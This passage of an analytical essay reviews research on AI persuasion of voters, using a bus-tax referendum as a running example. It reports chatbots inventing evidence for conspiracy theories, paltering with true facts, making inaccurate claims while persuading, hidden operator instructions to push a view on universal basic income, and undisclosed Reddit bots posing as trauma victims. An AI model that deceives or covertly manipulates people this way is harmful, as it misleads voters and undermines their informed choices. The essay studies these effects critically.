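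All of this evidence concerns national politics, and Americans hear about the two parties from many sources besides their feeds. A feed might have more influence over what the voter thinks her neighbours want, because nobody polls them about buses and she may have few other ways to find out. According to Hyska's theory of propaganda, this is the crucial effect in case 4, where opponents of the tax stop seeing that others oppose it too. Researchers could test for it by hiding one side's posts about a local issue and asking users how many people in their town they think are on each side.

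### What the results mean for cases 3 and 4

The results from X give a better idea than an invented 2 per cent of how a feed might affect the bus referendum. Suppose that a fifth of the 10,000 voters use the platform, and that without the feed's influence the measure would lose by 5,050 votes to 4,950. If the feed raises support among those 2,000 users by 5.5 points, the size of the shift on the Trump investigations, the measure gains 110 votes, more than the 51 it needs to pass. But the interval for that shift ran from 0.8 to 10.2 points, or 16 to 204 votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a feed would change the result.

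Effects on survey answers may not carry over to votes, and findings about Donald Trump may not apply to a bus tax. People probably have weaker opinions about the tax, which would make them easier to influence, but they will also see far fewer posts about it.

The experiment cannot establish whether the slant on X was unplanned (case 3) or deliberate (case 4), because it measured the effect of the feed as X was running it, not the reason for the slant. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company. This makes an unplanned slant more plausible but does not rule out a deliberate one. Even with a random sample, a researcher may be no better able than a user to tell case 3 from case 4.

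The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is the most relevant to case 4. It shows that somebody who controls a ranking can deliberately change how users feel within a week, and that most of them will not notice. Unlike the researchers, the owner can reach people on their phones, draw on every post on the platform and continue for as long as he likes. Still, Stray and colleagues used some of the best ideas in the field for six months and barely moved the average user, so the owner may also find it difficult to change opinions. Neither team tested whether a ranking can promote a position on a tax, which is different from reducing hostility between parties.

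These effect sizes don't show whether anyone was manipulated. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 SD, and following progressive creators moved them by about 0.1 SD. But participants in the creator experiment knew whom they were watching, while X's users could not see which posts the algorithm had passed over. Secretly boosting content is what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, even if it changes nobody's mind.

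The size of an effect matters more to other complaints. The worry that a platform has too much power over elections is much more serious if its feed can change 100 votes than if it can change two. Size also affects how much blame the platform deserves in case 3. A company that has read the results from X can no longer say it had no warning.

People could also disagree about whether the way the effect seems to work on X counts as ordinary persuasion. Users saw the activists' posts, decided they liked them and followed the accounts. Someone who sees this as ordinary persuasion would say that users looked at what was on offer and made up their own minds. A critic would reply that users were choosing from a selection in which activists had taken much of the space that news organisations would have had, and that they did not know this. Researchers could test which description fits better by telling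 half of the users what the algorithm had promoted and left out, then seeing whether those users still followed the same accounts.

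## Do chatbots persuade with good reasons?

Researchers can rarely tell why a post in a feed changed somebody's mind. It is easier to study why a chatbot did, because researchers can count the claims in the transcript and check whether they are true. The largest study so far did this for more than 91,000 political conversations.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google, classify a chatbot's output by how it affects people. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to damage their decision-making. Neither definition mentions the operator's motives.

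El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. A chatbot can likewise put a sound argument and an invented statistic in one paragraph.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade people to adopt a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

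The table shows how much more persuasive each change made the chatbots.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
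| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Other instructions were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's experiences, as some door-to-door canvassers do. The last two worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These results are mildly reassuring for anyone who expected chatbots to persuade through psychological tricks.

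In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the first row of the table. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say the studies that disagree with them on this point are smaller than theirs.

Chatbots that made more checkable claims tended to change more minds. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment.

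An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had tested against professionals, rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those conditions the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

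David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that someone who needs a million facts will "run out of good ones" and have to use some that are not so good. If he is right, chatbots make false claims because they have to produce more claims, and the false ones do not themselves make the chatbot more convincing. To test this, the researchers told one model to make things up. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

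The method of choosing between draft replies resembles that of the imaginary developer who trains a chatbot only to change minds. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most, and then sent that reply. With open models, the selected replies contained about one more claim per conversation, and accuracy fell by two percentage points. So the method selected for more information but not for truth. Under a theory like Klenk's, that indifference to truth would be manipulative even in conversations where every claim was true.

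### Three elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before elections. During the 2024 US presidential race, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

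Patricia Waldron of Cornell University reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that, in conversations about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of television-style advertisements tested in earlier elections. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

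Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, ended up 10 points closer to him than those whose chatbot supported his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. The gap was also about 10 points in Poland, but only 3 in the United States, probably because Americans had made up their minds more firmly about Trump.

Lin and colleagues also told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The gap fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. This is better evidence than a count of claims, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot without facts. But it shows only that people respond to what looks like evidence, which can include false statistics.

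The experiment closest to the bus referendum concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 23 points more supportive than those it urged to vote no (95 per cent interval 17 to 28). Few people have a settled opinion on a measure like this, or have had to defend one, and the same would be true of many local taxes.

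In all three countries, chatbots supporting the more right-wing candidate made claims that were less accurate. The gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in the United States, but only about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland when the chatbots could use facts. Lin and colleagues also found the American gap in 12 other models.

An AI model did the fact-checking here too, and it may have been biased. On a set of news articles, its ratings matched the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals matched one another. Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of its verdicts to a group split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. But some of its scores reflect more than factual error. It gave 25 out of 100 to a paragraph that many people would call slanted rather than false. The paragraph credited Trump's tax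 reforms with economic growth, and the model marked it down partly for not mentioning that the growth had begun under Obama.

Gordon Pennycook, one of the lead researchers, points out that social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that chatbots may reproduce imbalances in what the models have learned. In the Massachusetts experiment, chatbots on the two sides were about equally accurate, so a chatbot's accuracy seems to depend on the subject and on what people have written about it.

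### The contest with expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots are better at persuading than people. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. Participants exchanged text messages with a stranger or an AI, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in 2025.

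The human persuaders had a lot of help. Some were ordinary people who had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

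| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. The researchers also assessed each person separately in the first two experiments, and nobody was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

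In the fourth experiment, either the AI or a canvasser from the same fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

The AI's lead was large and consistent in typed conversations between strangers, but the conditions favoured it in some ways. People could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and debaters and canvassers are used to speaking rather than typing. A friend or a trusted local councillor might do better than any stranger.

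The AI's most obvious advantage was that it wrote longer messages much faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length for some participants. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

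### Is the number of claims the cause?

Because the researchers assigned the slower AI at random, the experiment is good evidence that writing more and faster makes an AI more persuasive. But the limit reduced length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment does not prove that the number of claims made the difference.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have other evidence that making more claims helps persuade people. Participants who got the limited AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much, so the limit seems to have affected information more than rapport. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

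Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. Yet they were about as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made about 12. Perhaps skilled people persuade more with each claim, for instance by choosing better ones. The number of claims seems to be the main reason the AI won, but it cannot be the only thing that makes someone persuasive.

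There is also the question of why a larger number of claims would persuade anybody. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possibilities, which their data cannot separate:

- Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener.
- People treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The second possibility can be legitimate. Suppose that each claim about the buses has a 5 per cent chance of addressing the voter's main concern, which is how her elderly neighbour will get to the hospital. The chance that at least one claim addresses it is then 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. If the claim that convinces her is true and relevant, she has gained a good reason that a slower speaker might never have mentioned.

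In the third possibility, she is relying on a mental shortcut. A chatbot that exploits it would be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if it said nothing false. The shortcut is reasonable, since someone who can give 30 relevant facts about a bus budget has usually studied it. But chatbots may make it unreliable, because they can list as many facts without having studied the budget.

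A reader would also struggle to check so many claims. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation average one every 23 seconds, and in that time she has to read them and write replies too.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

Most conspiracy theories are false, so they are a useful test of whether chatbots are better at leading people towards the truth than away from it. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories. Waldron describes a later experiment in which this worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so they were evidently not just deferring to a machine.

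In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then had a chatbot argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Their four experiments involved 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a theory they were unsure about. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be chance.

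The ordinary version of GPT-4o did much the same. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

Participants thought that the chatbots promoting conspiracy theories made stronger arguments and gave more new information than the chatbots debunking them, and were no more biased. In the first experiment, however, debunking produced more large shifts in belief. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

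In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and it raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the chatbot argued against the theory instead of for it. When it did argue for the theory as instructed, belief still rose by about two-thirds as much as before. It remained about as effective at arguing against conspiracy theories when asked to do so.

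It could do this because true statements can support a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A chatbot can mention that governments have run secret programmes, leave out what investigators found about the alleged one, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Daphne used the same technique to convince Charles that a closed shop was open. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to correct.

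The fourth experiment compared newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised people's belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, so people who talked to it became more sceptical. Developers can evidently build a model that is hard to use in this way, but most had not done so by early 2026.

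### Do listeners notice what is false?

A chatbot that gives people more information may give them better grounds for their opinions, or more claims than they can check. If people could check the claims, false ones should persuade them less than true ones.

In the contest with expert humans, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up; the correlation was 0.05, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

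This counts against the view that chatbots engage in ordinary persuasion because people can inspect and reject what they say. People could have rejected the false claims, but they mostly did not notice them.

On the other hand, lying does not seem to be especially effective. In the experiment with newer models, 41 per cent of Claude's claims for the conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89 per cent of Gemini's, but Claude changed people's beliefs more. (The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.)

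GPT-4o became much less persuasive when it had to tell the truth, most likely because this limited what it could say. Someone arguing that the moon landings were fake soon runs out of accurate material, unlike someone arguing that they were real. The drop is consistent with the findings above, because an honest chatbot can do worse on the wrong side of a question even if listeners are bad at spotting lies. But this protection depends on the developer making the chatbot honest, and it is weak where both sides have plenty of true things to say, as they would about a bus tax.

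None of these studies varied only whether the claims were true. To do that, researchers could write true and false versions of the same 20 claims, match them for length and detail, and assign them at random.

### What people know afterwards

People can move towards the right answer even when they have been badly informed. Most of these experiments measured opinions, and participants' feeling that they learned something is a poor substitute for testing what they know.

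A short quiz after the conversation would help show whether the chatbot had given the voter better grounds for her view. If it had, she should know more true things about the bus measure than before, including some that count against it, and believe no more false ones. If it had merely overwhelmed her, she might be more confident but no better at answering questions about the budget. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and others, who found that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. The quiz would be most revealing after a conversation with a chatbot that had been trying to persuade her.

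People use some judgment about whom to believe. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. It is sensible to be wary of a partisan adviser when you cannot check the advice, but that wariness may also lead people to reject accurate information from a chatbot because of its reputation.

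### Does the new belief survive a correction?

To avoid leaving people with false beliefs, Costello and colleagues followed each conversation in favour of a conspiracy theory with a correction. Participants learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about the aircraft ended up at 10 per cent. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a correction and kept their new scepticism.

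We would expect this if people had relied on the false claims and gave up the belief once they learned that those claims were untrue. It suggests that they were still open to reasons even while they were being misled. In ordinary politics, though, nobody corrects each false claim a minute later.

Another possible explanation is that people agree with whichever chatbot spoke last. Researchers could test this by giving an equally confident but false "correction" to people who had just heard accurate arguments, though they would then have to correct the false claim. If the false correction worked as well as a true one, the fact that a belief survived correction would be little evidence that the person had good grounds for it.

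Time alone weakens these effects. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that a campaign would get the most from a chatbot in the last days before a vote, when opponents have the least time to reply. The fading does not show that the reasons were bad, since people forget good arguments too.

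### When both sides have a chatbot

In almost all of these conversations, people heard only one side. If the voter heard from a chatbot on each side of the bus measure, and each could produce 37 claims, neither side would have more material. The better case might then win, because each chatbot could point out the other's errors faster than she could find them. But she might also give up after reading 74 claims and vote as her friends do.

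Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues discuss contests like this but did not run one. They cite an encouraging result from a 2024 paper by Khan and others, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Those debates were about questions with a correct answer, but there is no answer key for whether a town should pay more tax to have more buses.

The truth may also have an advantage in what people are willing to repeat. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the chatbot. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had changed private beliefs a great deal. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, although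 these posts were never published.

Equal access would not guarantee a fair contest, because a developer can still favour one side with a model that argues well for it and reluctantly for the other. GPT-5.2's refusals look admirable when the subject is a conspiracy theory, but the same behaviour on a ballot measure would let one company influence the outcome.

To test whether the better case wins, researchers could give two chatbots equally good material on the bus measure, then secretly replace some of one side's evidence with weaker evidence. Listeners would be responding to quality if that side became less persuasive, and to quantity if it could make up the loss just by adding more claims. The voter in case 1, who knows she has heard only one side, can simply ask the same chatbot for the best case against the buses.

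## Does hidden persuasion work in everyday use?

The voter in case 2 has no reason to ask for the other side, because she thinks the chatbot is only explaining a tax. We can learn little about her situation from most experiments on AI persuasion, because researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that argued about it from start to finish. In ordinary use, a chatbot with a secret instruction first needs a chance to bring up the subject.

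In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated topics, from baseball to sinus treatments. A more patient operator would tell the chatbot to bring up the subject only where it fitted, and a field experiment has tested how well that works.

### Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service with web search and voice conversations. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and about 4,400 people enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, partly by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences from it.

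In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction and everyone else used an ordinary one. The researchers also assigned 632 of the ordinary chatbot's users to have one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey, which 514 of them took. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

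The instruction concerned universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions attached. The chatbot had to argue against the user's existing view of UBI. It had to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then add a sentence or two for its side "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to add nothing if there was no natural opportunity. A second AI model looked for insertions that seemed forced, and the system deleted them if they came in the last paragraph of a reply.

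Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the secret-instruction group to encounter a mention of universal basic income (UBI), but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. Some mentions were poor advocacy, because a chatbot told to oppose UBI often began by describing its benefits. Only 44 per cent of the group encountered the chatbot clearly arguing its assigned side.

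The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI, in SD | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

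Velez and colleagues count the first result as statistically significant because they preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only whether opinions moved in the intended direction. The interval still reaches zero, so the hidden arguments may have had almost no effect. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no measurable effect and no clear sign that one was building.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

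Many people never heard the arguments, but that only partly explains the small effect. Among those who took the final survey, the secret instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who heard the chatbot argue its side. If the instruction affected only the people it reached in this way, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.14), which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

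Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase persuasion either. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. One likely reason is that passing remarks aren't very persuasive. The sentences that named UBI typically totalled 54 words in a conversation with hidden arguments, compared with 212 in the open one.

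Timing also favoured the open conversation. People answered the questions again as soon as it ended, whereas the last hidden argument might have been weeks old. Among people whose chats had given an opportunity for a hidden argument within 24 hours of the survey, the effect on each person reached was about 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the open conversation's. (The researchers did not choose these people at random, so they may differ from the others in other ways.) Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. In the contest between AI and expert humans, most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months. Open persuasion may therefore have much less than a tenfold advantage by the time people vote.

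The experiment's other limits could make it overstate or understate the effect of hidden persuasion in everyday use. Most American issues are more divisive than UBI, so hidden arguments about them would probably change opinions even less. Participants were also paid to keep chatting, and the researchers had redesigned the home page to create openings for persuasion. On the other hand, a determined company could write a pushier instruction, train the model to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. Its users would also have relied on its chatbot for years, and they would not have been told, as participants were, that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

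### How much users noticed

People who used the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that it felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them, with differences of about 0.13 points or less on a five-point scale. After the open conversation, the differences were about ten times as large.

Users in the secretly instructed group were also a little less willing to recommend the service or continue using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost, because it may drive users away. This is plausible, but the evidence is what people said they would do. Users in this group trusted the service about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages, although payment may have kept some of them using it.

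A gap of this size also appears only in an average over many people, so no particular voter could tell from it that her chatbot had an instruction about buses. She might find the chatbot slightly opinionated and keep using it. For anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence, the influence would still be largely hidden, because she would not know who was behind it or what they wanted.

### When the bias is part of the task

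The hidden arguments and the open conversation differed in length, subject and timing as well as in openness. Comparing them therefore cannot isolate the effect of secrecy or show that secrecy makes persuasion ineffective.

A pilot study on the same service is closer to case 2. In secret instructions about social media and mental health, the researchers told the chatbot either to argue that social media is beneficial or to give a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with it. Those who got the one-sided chatbot moved 0.17 SD towards its position, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about UBI. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and too small to detect after nine.

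The most persistent change was in what people thought experts believed. For eight weeks after the first survey, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot remained about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Similarly, someone might forget the arguments about a bus tax but still believe that economists support it.

Writing assistants can also influence people without openly arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that tended to suggest text favoring one side. The assistant's leaning shifted both the views in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. People may accept a sentence more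 readily once they have put it in their own post, but reading the suggestions alone could also have caused the shift.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which people discussed political topics with a liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral chatbot, without knowing which they had. The biased chatbots could influence people's opinions and decisions.

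In all of these studies, the task gave the AI an opening to influence people, whereas the UBI chatbot had to wait for one. Everyday requests can also provide an opening, because people commonly ask chatbots to write essays and articles about political issues. For this reason, *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 such issues with templates from real users' requests to make almost 2.5 million test prompts. If a popular model tended to write negatively about a policy whenever people asked for help writing about it, it could sway many of them even if no company had planned this.

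This makes the voter in case 2 more vulnerable than most people in the UBI experiment. She asks how the bus tax works, so the chatbot can spend the whole conversation on it.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

In 2025 it emerged that researchers in Zurich had been secretly running AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a post from the research organisation Forethought. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

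The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to persuade illegitimately will also behave unethically.

The users of ChangeMyView had asked to be persuaded and could see that someone was trying to do it. They did not know that the persuader was an AI or that the life story it gave was invented. The invented life story matters more, since a reader may give extra weight to what a trauma counsellor says about trauma. The case shows that undisclosed AI can persuade people outside a paid study, but these people had gone looking for an argument, which very few people do when they ask a chatbot for a recipe.

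### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses Anthropic's data from April and May. All figures below are shares of US conversations.

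| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | about 10% |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

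The figure in the first row is much lower than the one in the second mainly because it counts only conversations mainly about politics. In that data, politics was about as common a subject as home furnishing, and only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

These shares make political use look rarer than it is, because one person can have hundreds of conversations. If someone has 40 conversations in the weeks before a vote, and each has a 0.51 per cent chance of being about the election, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will be. The true share of people is probably lower, because some people talk about elections repeatedly and others never do. A survey cited in Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* found that about one in seven American voters used AI for election information in 2024.

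The share of conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and on ballot measures such as a local bus tax, where there is less news coverage.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. An operator who wanted to change his vote would have had those hours to try. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson knew it tended to agree with him and called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour,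 told NPR that a chatbot may reinforce a user's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

Chatbots do not reliably refuse to give voting advice. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that after two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative personas. OpenAI replied that the test was designed to provoke this and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists simply followed the criteria in the prompts. Both replies have some merit, since many people want help matching candidates to their views. But a biased operator could exploit this service to influence votes, because the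 voter has asked for the result and can't easily check how the chatbot reached it.

Campaigns have the opposite problem, because they have to approach people who never asked to hear from them. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to change their minds. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the people targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get replies from about 1,700, and between 170 and 340 would stay in touch that long.

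### The missing evidence from elections

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, so the polls had not missed a late swing towards the Republicans. Foreign governments have done no better. When OpenAI first reported on covert campaigns that used its models, it described five, some of which had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

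Although AI beats professionals in experiments, Linch similarly places its overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's, mainly because its effects in the world seem so limited.

The election results are weaker evidence than they look. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. The polls missed by four points, probably for reasons that had little to do with AI, and an error that large could easily hide a one-point shift in the other direction. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out the possibility that someone who controls a platform might manipulate its recommendations. The same gap exists for chatbots, because a secret instruction would not appear in any record of campaign spending.

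The covert campaigns and the text messages are better evidence because they show how hard it is for an outsider to get attention. Simon makes the same point, and the UBI experiment supports it. A chatbot's operator has an advantage because the user has already opened the conversation, but the operator still has to wait for the right subject to come up.

### The bus referendum again

A rough calculation shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose again that the bus measure is losing by 5,050 votes to 4,950, so its supporters need 51 opponents to switch. The operator of one popular chatbot secretly tells it to argue for the measure. The number of opponents who switch is then:

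switched votes = opponents × reach × exposure × effect

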